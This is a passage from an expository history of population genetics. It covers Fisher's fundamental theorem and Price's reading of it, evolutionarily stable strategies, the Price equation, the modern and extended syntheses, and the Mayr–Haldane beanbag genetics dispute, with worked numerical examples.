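Selection may take a population only to a low peak. If the fitnesses of AA, Aa and aa are 1, 0.9 and 1.1, the landscape has a valley where q, the frequency of a, is 1/3. A population that starts with q below 1/3 loses the allele and stays at a mean fitness of 1, although a population consisting only of aa would have a mean fitness of 1.1. Wright meant his shifting balance theory to explain how species escape from such low peaks. Chance changes in allele frequency take a small group across the valley, and selection then takes it up the higher peak. In this example, chance could easily carry a group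 of ten across, but almost never a group of several hundred.

### Populations that move downhill

A population can also descend with no help from chance. Suppose asexual organisms meet in pairs and their payoffs are numbers of offspring. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator nothing. If x is the share of cooperators and meetings are random,

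w_C = 3x, w_D = 1 + 4x, and w̄ = 1 + 3x − x².

Defectors are fitter than cooperators at every value of x, so selection always favours them. Yet mean fitness, w̄, is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when nobody does.

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25% | 1.70 |
| 13 | 0.2% | 1.01 |

The cause is *frequency dependence*, meaning that how well an organism does depends on how common the different types are. A landscape with fixed heights cannot usefully represent this population, because selection moves the population steadily towards the lowest point. Birch cites a 1967 model by Sacks in which frequency-dependent selection keeps a population stable at a fitness minimum.

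Mean fitness can fall even when each genotype's fitness is constant, if fitness depends on more than one locus. The cause is *recombination*, which reshuffles parental alleles at different loci into new combinations. For example, a population of sexual organisms with one copy of each gene might start as half AB and half ab. Both types have a fitness of 1, while the mismatched types Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. Half of all matings are between AB and ab, and if the loci are on different chromosomes, half of the offspring of those matings are mismatched. Mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.875. Selection then removes half of the mismatched organisms, but mating produces more, and the mean falls to 0.839 in the next generation and eventually to about 0.82. If the loci are linked, meaning close together on one chromosome, recombination is rarer and the loss is smaller.

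This example is fragile, because if AB became slightly more common than ab, A and B would both spread and mean fitness would recover. In 1964 the Australian statistician Patrick Moran found a more robust case, a two-locus model in which mean fitness decreases and the population settles far from any peak. He concluded that the idea of an adaptive landscape was mistaken. Ewens (2008), in *On Haldane’s ‘defense of beanbag genetics’*, accepts that such declines are real but says they appear to be neither large nor frequent. Frequency dependence is probably the more serious problem, since animals and plants constantly compete, fight and cooperate.

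### What Fisher's theorem is about

By the 1960s most geneticists thought that Fisher's theorem held only in special cases. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that it was correct and that they had misread it. Fisher had divided the change in mean fitness into a part due to natural selection and a part due to the environment, and his theorem concerned only the first part. Readers could not understand the theorem because Fisher had no symbol for this partial change, its most important term, and described it in words, often leaving out the qualification "due to natural selection". Price also found many misprints, and concluded that the 1958 edition of Fisher's book printed an old and a new version of the same argument one after the other.

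To find the partial change, one fits the straight line that best predicts fitness from the number of copies of an allele, just as Fisher had done for height. The slope of the line is the allele's *average effect*. Here is a population that has been mating at random, with both alleles equally common:

| Genotype | Share of population | Fitness | Prediction from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | ¼ | 0.9 | 1.0 |
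| Aa | ½ | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| AA | ¼ | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Mean fitness is 1.1, and each extra copy of A adds 0.1 to the predicted fitness. The variance of the predictions, which is the additive variance, is ¼ × 0.1² + ¼ × 0.1² = 0.005. Selection raises the frequency of A from 50 to about 52.3 per cent, so the average organism has about 0.045 more copies of it. If each copy still added 0.1, mean fitness would rise by about 0.0045. This is the partial change, and it equals the additive variance divided by mean fitness, 0.005/1.1. *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Ewens and Lessard, 2015) states the theorem in this form for generations that do not overlap.

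The total change depends on how the organisms mate. Fisher imagined a plant that crosses with others when pollinators are present and otherwise fertilises itself.

| Mating | Heterozygotes in next generation | Partial change in mean fitness | Total change in mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.9% | +0.0045 | +0.0043 |
| Self-fertilisation | 27.3% | +0.0045 | −0.0409 |

Selection has the same effect on allele frequencies in both cases. But half the offspring of a self-fertilised heterozygote are homozygotes, which in this example are less fit, so mean fitness falls.

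Fisher counted every change in an allele's average effect as a change in the environment, even if it resulted from a change in the frequencies of other genes. For the cooperators and defectors, the partial change in mean fitness between generations 8 and 9 is +0.25 and the total change is −0.32. Fisher would have to attribute the difference of −0.57 to a worsening environment, although the only change is that each organism now meets more defectors.

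Price was disappointed by the theorem he had rescued. According to the theorem, selection always makes a population fitter for the conditions of a moment ago, but the conditions keep changing, so the gains need not accumulate. He thought selection was about as likely to lower mean fitness as to raise it. He also pointed out that a population's average growth rate must stay close to zero in the long run, since the species would otherwise die out or cover the Earth. This was why Fisher had found the total change in mean fitness uninteresting.

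Later writers have disagreed about whether the partial change is the part due to selection. Ewens (1989), in *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, brought Price's reading to the attention of population geneticists but denied that it is. Selection changes allele frequencies and so often changes average effects too, and the partial change leaves out this second consequence. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested in 2008 that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, if "environment" includes the other genes in the population. Birch answers that selection itself changes that environment when genes interact or fitness depends on frequency, so the suggestion only restates the cases in which mean fitness was already known to rise.

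Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends Fisher's use of the partial change to measure selection. He considers a population in which all genotypes have equal fitness, so selection cannot act. Self-fertilisation can still change its average height if heterozygotes are not exactly halfway in height between the homozygotes. A measure of selection should therefore exclude changes of this kind, and the partial change does. He also argues that selection has no foresight, so later changes in the fitness of each genotype should not count as its effects. The first argument shows only that some of the change Fisher excluded is not due to selection. The second seems to confuse what selection responds to with what it causes. Defectors spread because of their present advantage, but their spread still causes the later fall in everyone's fitness.

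In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) thinks neither side will persuade the other. He derives Fisher's division from the rule for the change in a product, Δ(bp) = bΔp + p'Δb, where b is an average effect, p an allele frequency and p' its new value. The first term gives the change in mean fitness that would have occurred if allele frequencies had changed as they did but average effects had stayed the same. Frank regards this as a legitimate way to isolate one cause, much as a physicist isolates gravity from friction. But Fisher's partial change does not determine whether a population's mean fitness will rise, just as gravity alone does not determine where a ball will land.

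Biologists still use the theorem to measure adaptation. *Estimating the additive genetic variance for relative fitness* (Arun, Angus-Henry and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating that variance from changes in allele frequency. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, a 2026 field study, says in its introduction that it is still unclear how fast mean fitness changes in nature. Other theorists are looking for a different quantity that selection does not reduce. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) proposes one for populations with random drift and frequency-dependent selection, provided that selection is weak.

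### Stable strategies in place of maxima

If selection can take a population to the lowest point of its landscape, a biologist needs another way to predict where it will stop. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price, who had published his paper on Fisher's theorem the year before, proposed the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS. This is a strategy that, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative can displace. Write E(S, T) for the payoff to an organism that plays S against one that plays T. S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, either

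E(S, S) > E(T, S), or E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

In the example above, defection is an ESS, because a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 while the defectors get 1 from each other. Cooperation is not an ESS, because a lone defector among cooperators gets 5 while the cooperators get 3 from each other.

An ESS can also involve a mixture of behaviours. Suppose two animals contest food worth 4 units of fitness. "Hawks" fight each other until one is injured and loses 10 units, while "doves" retreat from hawks and share with each other. Two hawks get −3 each on average, a hawk takes all 4 from a dove, and two doves get 2 each. If others play hawk with probability p, a hawk can expect 4 − 7p and a dove 2 − 2p. These are equal at p = 0.4, and playing hawk with this probability is the ESS. The average payoff is then 1.2. The animals would get 2 each if they were all doves, but this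 would not last because the first hawk to appear would get 4.

Fisher's argument about the sex ratio already had this form. When parents as a whole invest equally in sons and daughters, no parent gains by investing unequally. In a species whose males do nothing but mate, the population could grow faster if fewer of its members were male, but selection does not bring this about.

At an ESS, each organism's payoff is as high as it can be given what the others are doing, but mean fitness may be very low. Economists call such a state a *Nash equilibrium*. The definition doesn't guarantee that an ESS exists, or that a population will reach one. In some games like rock-paper-scissors, each type beats one rival and loses to another, so the population can cycle indefinitely. Biologists have found such cycles in the mating tactics of side-blotched lizards.

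### The Price equation

In 1970 Price published an equation that holds for almost any population, whether or not it is approaching an equilibrium. Let z be any measurable trait, w the number of offspring an individual leaves, and Δz the difference between the average trait of its offspring and its own. The change in the population's average trait is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. E is the average over all parents, so the second term measures how far offspring differ from their parents, weighted by the number of offspring.

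The two large and two small organisms from the first section show how the equation works. Let z be 1 for a large organism and 0 for a small one. Large organisms average 1.5 offspring and small ones 0.5, so w̄ is 1 and the covariance is 0.25. One offspring out of four was small where its parent was large, so the second term is −0.25. The two terms cancel, so the average stays the same. This case is an exception to Lewontin's verbal conditions, but the Price equation holds without exception and divides the outcome exactly into selection and faulty inheritance.

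The equation is so general because it needs only a record of which offspring belong to which parents. It does not require genes, random mating or constant fitness. Frank shows that it is the product rule again. He also shows that economists use the same algebra to divide a wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in, say, education and a part due to differences in pay for the same education. On its own, he writes, such a division only describes change, and it acquires a causal meaning only when someone adds assumptions.

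Critics such as the economist Matthijs van Veelen object that the equation therefore predicts nothing by itself. Calculating the covariance and the differences between parents and offspring requires knowing how many offspring each parent left and what they were like, and anyone who knows that can find the new average directly. The result also does not determine what happens in the next generation, because both terms can change. In the example, the large organisms might breed true next time. The critics are right that a forecast requires a further model of what determines fitness and inheritance, but the equation's defenders mostly use it to compare models and to check which part of a change an argument leaves out.

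### Organisms that act as if maximising

Biologists who study behaviour ask what an animal would do if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, and then check whether it does so. They seldom calculate allele frequencies. Since 1999 Alan Grafen, an Oxford biologist, has tried to justify this practice mathematically in a project he calls Formal Darwinism. He seeks to link the Price equation to an *optimisation programme*, a device from economics that specifies a set of options and a quantity to maximise. Here the options are phenotypes (an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour) and the quantity is expected fitness relative to the population average.

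Two further concepts connect the two sides. There is *scope for selection* if organisms differ in fitness, so that some heritable score, real or hypothetical, would be expected to change. There is *potential for positive selection* if selection would favour some available phenotype were it present. Grafen proved four links in 2002:

1. If every organism has the best available phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential.
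2. If all are equally far from the best, there is potential but no scope.
3. If organisms differ in fitness, there is scope, and the expected change in each allele's frequency is its covariance with relative fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best available phenotype.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that parents pass on their alleles fairly, and that all organisms face the same options with the same consequences. They also assume that one organism's fitness does not depend on what others do. In 2006 Grafen relaxed part of this last assumption by replacing an organism's own reproduction with inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on relatives, but frequency dependence remained a difficulty.

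Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish maximisation. Biologists want to know whether organisms are optimal when evolution reaches equilibrium, and the absence of scope and potential is not the same as equilibrium. The sickle-cell allele is at a stable equilibrium although people with different genotypes have very different fitnesses. Conversely, if everyone in a population is a heterozygote and heterozygotes have the best phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential, but after one round of random mating half the offspring are homozygotes with inferior phenotypes. The links also do not imply that successive changes lead towards the optimum, since they hold even in a population that changes in cycles. Grafen has himself pointed out examples of the first two kinds, and admits that they may cast doubt on what the links mean.

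Some biologists take a more favourable view. *The purpose of adaptation* treats Fisher's theorem as a formal basis for the idea that organisms appear designed to maximise their fitness, without claiming that they fully succeed. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha finds that Grafen's programme only partly explains adaptation. It does not cover frequency-dependent selection or deal satisfactorily with cases where genetic constraints lower a population's fitness. He still defends treating an organism as an agent with a goal, provided its traits work together towards a single end. He is more critical of treating selection itself as an agent that chooses the best design for a species.

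### Which claims survive

The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein proposed in 1996 that genetic obstacles to optimality are often temporary. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line. The equilibrium at the sickle-cell locus would be an early stop, because a mutation that gave resistance to malaria without causing anaemia could still invade. The last stop, where no available mutation can do better, should be a Nash equilibrium. To reach it, a population needs a supply of suitable mutations and an environment that favours the same traits for long enough. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman therefore expect populations in short-lived conflicts, for instance in a newly colonised habitat, to get no further than an early stop.

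The most defensible general version of the claim that selection optimises is that organisms tend to acquire traits that serve their own reproduction about as well as any available alternative, given what other organisms do. This applies when selection is consistent over a long period, there is enough heritable variation, and no genetic obstacle persists. Even then it is only a tendency, because some populations cycle. The stronger claim that selection raises a population's mean fitness is reliable only under the narrow conditions of Wright's equation, or when departures from them are small. Fisher's theorem holds far more widely, but it guarantees only a partial change in mean fitness, which other changes can reverse.

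Birch suggests using the conditional version in reverse. Some traits come close to the best available design, so their history probably met the special conditions that optimisation requires. Biologists can then look for evidence of those conditions, such as a long period of steady selection or genes that could vary independently. Mathematicians can work out which conditions would be sufficient, but finding out whether a particular species met them takes field and laboratory work.

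## What the equations left out: development, ecology and the origin of species

Fisher, Haldane and Wright took the fitness of each genotype as given, so their equations left out how organisms develop and what food, predators and weather they encounter. Rao and Nanjundiah describe the standard calculation as a cycle that runs from the genotypes of fertilised eggs to those of adults, then to the alleles in eggs and sperm, and then to the next generation. Each step covers many events in the lives of organisms, which the modeller replaces with a few probabilities.

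Even Mendel's rules include one about development. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* notes that his laws of segregation and independent assortment concern inheritance, while his law of dominance concerns the effect of two different alleles on the organism that carries them. Population geneticists took dominance as given in their equations. Wright looked to physiology to explain it. Half the usual amount of an enzyme often works nearly as well as the full amount, so one working copy of a gene can be enough.

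The form of Darwin's theory made development easier to leave out. Levins and Lewontin, in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, contrast the theory with earlier ones, in which a species changes because each of its members changes during its own life. In Darwin's theory, a species can change through shifts in the proportions of different kinds of individuals, even if the individuals themselves stay the same. One can therefore study those proportions without asking how any individual developed.

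The equations also dealt mainly with change within a species. Haldane discussed the origin of species in *The Causes of Evolution*, but in words. He suggested that a new species might arise when a small, unrepresentative group became isolated, or when a hybrid doubled its chromosomes. Chromosome doubling had produced a new primrose, *Primula kewensis*, at Kew Gardens. Two species with 18 chromosomes each gave a hybrid that was sterile because its pollen and eggs received unworkable mixtures of the two sets. On a few shoots the number doubled to 36, so each chromosome could pair with its own copy, and the shoots set seed. Crosses between the new primrose and either parent species give mostly sterile plants with 27 chromosomes, so it was a separate species almost at once. Sarkar (2002), in *Evolutionary Theory in the 1920s*, writes that biologists have largely rejected Haldane's view of such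 doubling, but botanists still consider it a common origin of plant species.

No equation of the period explained why particular species exist. Haldane told Mayr in a 1963 letter that living species were probably a small fraction of those the available genes could have formed, and that these ones exist largely for historical reasons.

### Dobzhansky, Mayr and Simpson

Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian-born geneticist working in the United States, brought population genetics to naturalists in *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937). He defined evolution as change in the genetic composition of populations, and he explained Wright's landscape and random drift mostly in prose. He later said that when he read Wright's papers, he examined the biological assumptions and the conclusions and trusted the mathematics in between.

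Dobzhansky and Wright also worked together on wild fruit flies from California, which carry several arrangements of one chromosome that can be told apart under a microscope. When Dobzhansky put flies with two of these arrangements, Standard and Chiricahua, into cages, the populations settled at about 70 per cent Standard. In Fisher's formula for heterozygote advantage, q = s/(s + t), q is the stable frequency of Chiricahua, and s and t are the disadvantages of flies with two Standard and two Chiricahua chromosomes, compared with flies that have one of each. If q is 30 per cent, t must be about 7/3 times s. Wright could estimate s and t separately from the speed at which the populations approached this balance. Neither the formula nor the cage experiments explained why the heterozygotes did better.

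Dobzhansky made an important advance on the origin of species without equations. Many pairs of species produce sterile hybrids, and selection seems unable to bring this about. If Aa organisms were sterile, a new allele A in a population of aa organisms would occur only in sterile heterozygotes and would vanish. Dobzhansky's explanation involves two loci. Suppose that a population of aabb organisms splits in two, and that A spreads in one half and B in the other. Each new allele is harmless among the genes it spreads with, so neither population goes through a sterile stage. When the two populations meet, their AaBb hybrids carry A and B together for the first time, and this combination may cause sterility.

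William Bateson had published the same idea in 1909, and Hermann Muller developed it further. Allen Orr derived a formal consequence only in 1995, by counting the untested combinations. After K changes in the two lines, up to K(K − 1)/2 pairs of alleles have never occurred together, which is 45 after ten changes and 190 after twenty. Incompatibilities should therefore accumulate faster and faster.

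In *Systematics and the Origin of Species* (1942), Ernst Mayr defined a species as a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with other such groups. He argued that new species usually form when a barrier such as the sea separates a population from the rest. His evidence came from museum collections of birds from New Guinea and the Pacific islands, in which island birds showed every stage between a slight local variety and a distinct species. In *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1944), the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson measured rates of change in fossils. He used Wright's landscape to picture how browsing horses gave rise to grazing ones, but calculated no allele frequencies.

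Mayr later summed up the evolutionary synthesis in two claims. The first was that small genetic changes, recombination and selection can explain gradual evolution, and the second was that the origin of species and larger groups is consistent with known genetic mechanisms. The second claim is weaker, because many histories are consistent with the same genetics.

Historians disagree about how much the naturalists owed to the mathematics. Mayr admitted that he did not know Haldane's work until about 1947, five years after publishing his own book, and he told Richard Lewontin that advanced theoretical analyses had been unnecessary for evolutionary biologists. Lewontin disagreed, arguing that biologists need the mathematics to decide whether an experiment answers the question they are asking. Sarkar calls Mayr's account self-serving. He argues that Haldane's 1932 book had already joined population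 genetics to the study of chromosomes and biochemistry, and that the models' main achievement was to show that natural selection was sufficient to produce the changes in the geological record. Haldane had reached that conclusion from more than forty models.

Mayr did not know Haldane's work, which is good evidence that a naturalist could work out how barriers divide species without reading the equations. But the equations may still have influenced him through Dobzhansky, whom he had read and who had put Wright's results into prose. Naturalists had been describing geographical varieties since Darwin's time, yet many geneticists had still doubted that selection on small differences was enough.

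### Waddington's complaint

The embryologist and geneticist C. H. Waddington raised a different objection at an Oxford symposium in 1952. He accepted that genetics had explained evolution in outline, but complained that the mathematical theory had produced no "noteworthy quantitative statements about evolution" and very few new ideas.

Haldane replied in his foreword to the symposium volume (1953) that some results had become so familiar that biologists had forgotten where they came from. People had once found it obvious that dominant characters must drive out recessive ones, which the Hardy–Weinberg result disproves. Haldane also listed the slow loss of variation in small populations, the balance between mutation and selection, and the preservation of variation by heterozygote advantage. This was a good answer to the charge that there were few new ideas, but a weaker one to the charge about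 quantities, because everything on the list is a general principle. His best-known measurement, the 50 per cent advantage of dark peppered moths, had still not persuaded most biologists.

Haldane's list also contained nothing about embryos. According to *Waddington, Conrad Hal*, an encyclopedia biography, genetics progressed rapidly after 1900 but separated heredity from embryology in doing so. In a Leeds doctoral thesis, Lewin (1998) connects the exclusion of development from evolutionary theory with the growing dominance of selection as an explanation.

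Waddington's own theory was that development is *canalised*, meaning that it tends to reach the same result despite small disturbances or genetic differences. In a 1953 experiment he heated fruit-fly pupae, which caused some to develop without a small wing vein, and bred from those. After about fourteen generations, a few flies lacked the vein even without heating. Selection explains this result, although it looks like the inheritance of an acquired character. The heat had revealed genetic differences that normally have no visible effect, and Waddington's breeding had accumulated the alleles that make the vein easier to lose.

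In a simple model of this explanation, a hidden tendency to lose the vein follows a normal curve. The vein disappears only in flies whose tendency is more than 3.75 standard deviations above the original average, and heating raises the tendency by 3.5 standard deviations.

| | Lack the vein when heated | Lack the vein without heating |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 40% | 0.01% |
| After selection raises the average by 1.6 standard deviations | 91% | 1.6% |

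The statistics here are no harder than Fisher's, but the threshold and the effect of heat are facts about how wings develop, and they can't be calculated from allele frequencies. Waddington did not turn his ideas into a general theory that others could use in this way. In *C. H. Waddington and Modern Evolutionary Theory*, Polikoff rejects Waddington's claim to have reformulated the subject and finds that he seldom treated specific evolutionary problems in depth.

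### Lewontin's two maps

In *The Genetic Basis of Evolutionary Change* (1974), Lewontin described exactly what the models skipped. Let G be the genotypes in a population and P its phenotypes. A complete account of one generation has four steps:

G → P → P′ → G′ → next G.

In the first step, organisms develop from their genotypes. In the second, some survive and mate and others do not, which changes the mixture of phenotypes from P to P′. The third step is to work out which genotypes the successful organisms carry, and the fourth is to apply Mendel's rules. Population geneticists usually avoid the first and third steps by assigning a fitness directly to each genotype.

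Suppose that in one plant species, AA grows taller than aa in wet soil and shorter in dry soil, and that tall plants set 20 per cent more seed than short ones in either soil. If 80 per cent of the ground is wet, the average fitness of AA is 1.16 and that of aa is 1.04. If only 20 per cent is wet, the two figures are reversed. Fitness measured in one valley may therefore give the wrong direction of change in another, even though the genes and the advantage of being tall are the same in both.

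The third step matters because organisms that look alike can carry different alleles. Suppose that tallness is dominant and that three-quarters of the plants in each of two populations are tall. In the first population, a quarter of the plants are AA, half Aa and a quarter aa. In the second, whose plants have been fertilising themselves, three-quarters are AA and the rest are aa. A gardener removes all the short plants from both and lets the others mate at random. In the next generation, one-ninth of the first population is short and none of the second is.

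Plant and animal breeders take another shortcut by working only with phenotypes. *Evolutionary Theory of Genotypes and Phenotypes* notes that Fisher's 1918 theory did not allow for selection on the phenotype, but breeders later used it to predict the results of selection. If half the total variance is additive and the chosen parents average 6 cm above the mean, their offspring should average about 3 cm above it. This works well for a few generations under steady conditions, but over longer periods selection and changes in the environment alter the variances.

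Lewontin also doubted that biologists could measure the fitnesses their theory required. Suppose that 50 per cent of organisms with one genotype survive and 50.5 per cent of those with another, an advantage of 1 per cent. A biologist would have to follow about 80,000 organisms of each genotype for the difference to be twice its standard error. Yet Haldane's calculations imply that such an advantage can transform a species in a geologically short time. Lewontin concluded that population genetics had contributed little to understanding how species form and nothing to understanding how they become extinct.

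### Stories about adaptation

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* attacked the habit of guessing what a trait is for without being able to trace how it develops or measure its effect on fitness. They complained that many biologists divided organisms into separate traits, invented a use for each, and replaced any story that failed with another of the same kind. The spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that support the domes of St Mark's in Venice. They exist because a dome rests on round arches, although mosaics fill them so well that the architecture seems designed around the mosaics. Some traits may similarly be by-products of growth, and others may result from chance or ancestry.

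One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, first before the females had laid and again afterwards. The residents attacked the model fiercely at first and less later. Barash inferred that males guard against rivals only while a rival could still father the young. Gould and Lewontin objected that the birds might have got used to the model, and that showing it to other males for the first time after laying would have tested this.

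Mayr replied in 1983 that a biologist should try adaptive explanations first, because nobody can prove directly that a trait arose by chance. John Maynard Smith had already defended models of optimal design in 1978. He argued that their users test whether they have correctly identified the costs, benefits and limits in a particular case, not whether nature optimises in general. Geoffrey Parker applied this approach to mating in dung flies. A male that mates for longer fertilises more of a female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less, and he could spend the time looking for another female. Parker calculated from these quantities that the best duration was 41 minutes, and the observed average was about 36. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later objected to the comparison with architecture, because builders can fill the corners under a dome in several ways.

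Gould and Lewontin were right that a plausible use for a trait is not evidence of selection, and Barash's study, which lacked a control, is a fair example. Their alternatives need testing just as much, because "by-product of growth" can also be a plausible but untested explanation. Mayr's rule has a related weakness, since failing to think of a non-adaptive explanation does not support an adaptive one.

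### The extended synthesis

The strongest criticism of the models came from Provine, the historian who had done most to record their origins. In the 2001 afterword to his book, he called the models of the early 1930s "an impediment to understanding evolutionary biology" and described the synthesis as a narrowing of the factors that biologists were willing to consider. Yet a 1998 paperback he edited with Mayr includes his judgement that the synthesis was an event of the first importance. Sarkar thinks the narrowing was insignificant because few biologists had ever supported the excluded mechanisms. That is hard to reconcile with the popularity of Lamarckism and other rivals to natural selection around 1900. Sarkar argues more convincingly that biologists had less reason to look for other causes of adaptation once they knew that selection was sufficient.

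Since the mid-2000s, other biologists have argued for an *extended evolutionary synthesis*, which would give more weight to four subjects:

- **Developmental bias.** Some variants arise more readily than others. Adult centipedes always have an odd number of pairs of legs, for instance.
- **Plasticity.** One genotype can produce different forms. Some water fleas grow protective helmets when they detect predators.
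- **Non-genetic inheritance.** Parents pass on more than DNA sequences. A toadflax with abnormal flowers has the usual sequence of a flower gene, but with chemical marks that silence it.
- **Niche construction.** Organisms change the conditions under which selection acts on them, as beavers do when they build dams.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces these ideas to the "organicists" of the 1930s, who emphasised how organisms respond to their surroundings as they develop. Supporters propose on their website, Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, that the new framework be used alongside the traditional one. In a 2014 exchange in *Nature*, Gregory Wray and colleagues answered that the four subjects deserve study but are "add-ons" to selection, drift, mutation, recombination and gene flow, and that evolutionary theory has always grown this way.

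Part of the disagreement is about which question is at issue. Lewens, in *The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis*, separates empirical questions, such as how common non-genetic inheritance is, from historical questions about what the original synthesis contained and philosophical ones about what counts as an evolutionary process. Rama (2026), in *The problem of models*, adds the question of whether the standard equations are adequate, and finds four answers without choosing among them:

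| Position | Answer |
|---|---|
| Strong accretionist | The existing equations are enough. |
| Mild accretionist | The equations will grow, as they always have, and this is no break with the past. |
| Mild radical | The tools can stay, but they need new assumptions and new uses. |
| Strong radical | Some phenomena require changes to the framework itself. |

Non-genetic inheritance makes the choice concrete. Suppose that a chemical mark gives an asexual organism a 10 per cent advantage, that a fraction u of offspring lose it, and that none regain it. If p is the share of organisms with the mark, then

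p′ = 1.1(1 − u)p / (1 + 0.1p).

This is the two-type equation with mutation added, as an accretionist would expect. When u is one in 100,000, a typical rate for a gene, nearly every organism ends up with the mark. When u is 5 per cent, the mark settles at 45 per cent of the population, and when u is 30 per cent it disappears despite its advantage. Haldane's argument that mutation cannot prevail against selection depended on low mutation rates, so it doesn't automatically extend to other kinds of inheritance. The mild radicals seem right that old equations with new assumptions can give very different conclusions, but this case, at least, doesn't need a new framework.

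Critics often complain that the extended synthesis lacks such models. *From natural theology to the extended synthesis* lists this among the main objections, along with the lack of new or better predictions. Rama answers the first objection by reviewing two decades of models that include the disputed processes. Many of these models modify standard tools, and leading advocates of the extended synthesis used ordinary population genetics to study niche construction in the 1990s.

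The dispute has recently sharpened in the study of human evolution. Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, began their critique after anonymous reviewers told graduate students that their theory was out of date and that the extended synthesis was the remedy. They found many reviews and position papers in this field but little analysis of data and no formal theory, and they call the result another idiom for "adaptationist stories". *Investigating Development in Human Evolution* is more hopeful, and considers how developmental processes might change how we interpret differences among fossil humans and their relatives. Roseman and Auerbach do not deny that development matters, but they argue that quantitative genetics already provides ways to study it, and that advocates of the extended synthesis have not shown that plasticity explains human traits better than selection on genes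 or random drift.

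## The dispute between Mayr and Haldane over beanbag genetics

Waddington complained in 1952 that the mathematical theory of evolution had produced few new ideas. Ernst Mayr criticised the theory more strongly in 1959, and his friend Haldane eventually replied with its best-known defence.

### The exchange, 1959–1964

In June 1959 Mayr gave the opening lecture at a symposium in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, marking the centenary of the *Origin*. Rao and Nanjundiah recount that he described a "classical" period of population genetics, in which biologists had treated evolution as adding some genes to a beanbag and taking others out. He said a newer population genetics was concerned with how genes interact. He granted that the classical work had restored the prestige of natural selection, but then asked "what, precisely, has been the contribution of this mathematical school", by which he meant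 Fisher, Haldane and Wright.

Haldane was not at the symposium because the United States had refused him a visa. He had moved to India in 1957 and seems not to have heard about the lecture for years. Mayr stayed with him in Calcutta as a welcome guest soon after the lecture. Wright, who had chaired a session at the symposium, replied in a long 1960 review of the published proceedings. He wrote that Mayr had seriously misrepresented the field, and that interaction between genes was the central theme of most classical population genetics.

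Mayr repeated his criticism in *Animal Species and Evolution* (1963) and arranged for his publisher to send Haldane the proofs. He wrote that to consider genes as independent units is "meaningless from the physiological as well as the ...". Haldane replied by letter that he was an "unrepentant 'beanbag geneticist'", and in June he warned Mayr that a more serious attack was on its way, which was published in the spring of 1964 as *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics*. In it Haldane explained that he had to "hold the fort" because Fisher was dead and Wright was too gentle to counterattack, apparently unaware that Wright had already done so.

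The journal's editor invited Mayr to respond, but Mayr did not want to. In a letter of 3 June 1964, he told Haldane, "It is all a matter of emphasis". He accepted that some beanbag genetics was the necessary basis for everything else, but still thought that it could explain only the most elementary evolutionary phenomena and that it had often done harm. Haldane died that December.

Mayr had claimed that the mathematical results were mostly obvious, that fitness values for single genes are misleading because genes interact, and that the models explain little about how new species form. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

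### Were the results obvious?

Haldane answered the charge of obviousness with cases where a reasonable verbal argument goes wrong. The biologist Lancelot Hogben had recently called mutation the "pace-maker of evolution". One could argue that mutation is the slowest process involved and must therefore set the speed of the rest. Haldane replied that in a species with several hundred thousand members, almost every mutation occurs several times in each generation, so waiting for mutations does not slow selection down. He admitted that this too was a verbal argument and that only algebra could be decisive.

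Ewens doubts that the algebra is decisive either. Few mutations are beneficial, most of those few die out, and Wright himself once described evolution as limited by the mutation rate. A short calculation shows how both sides could be right. If a useful mutation occurs at rate μ, a population of N organisms produces 2Nμ new copies of it per generation. Each copy has a chance of about 2k of surviving, where k is its advantage, so the average wait for a successful copy is 1/(4Nμk) generations. With an advantage of 1 per cent:

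| Breeding population | Mutation rate | Wait for a successful copy | Time for it to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 generations | about 1,850 generations |
| 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 2.5 million generations | about 1,460 generations |

Selection sets the rate of evolution in the larger population, while mutation sets it in the smaller one. The mutation rates Haldane knew included any change to a gene that had a visible effect. A change to one particular DNA base is much rarer, so his reply covers fewer cases than he supposed. Hogben's claim is exactly right for mutations with no effect on fitness. Each new mutant copy has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually taking over, so the population replaces alleles at a rate of 2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ, whatever its size. Haldane had refuted the argument that mutation must set the rate of evolution, but not the claim that it sometimes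 does.

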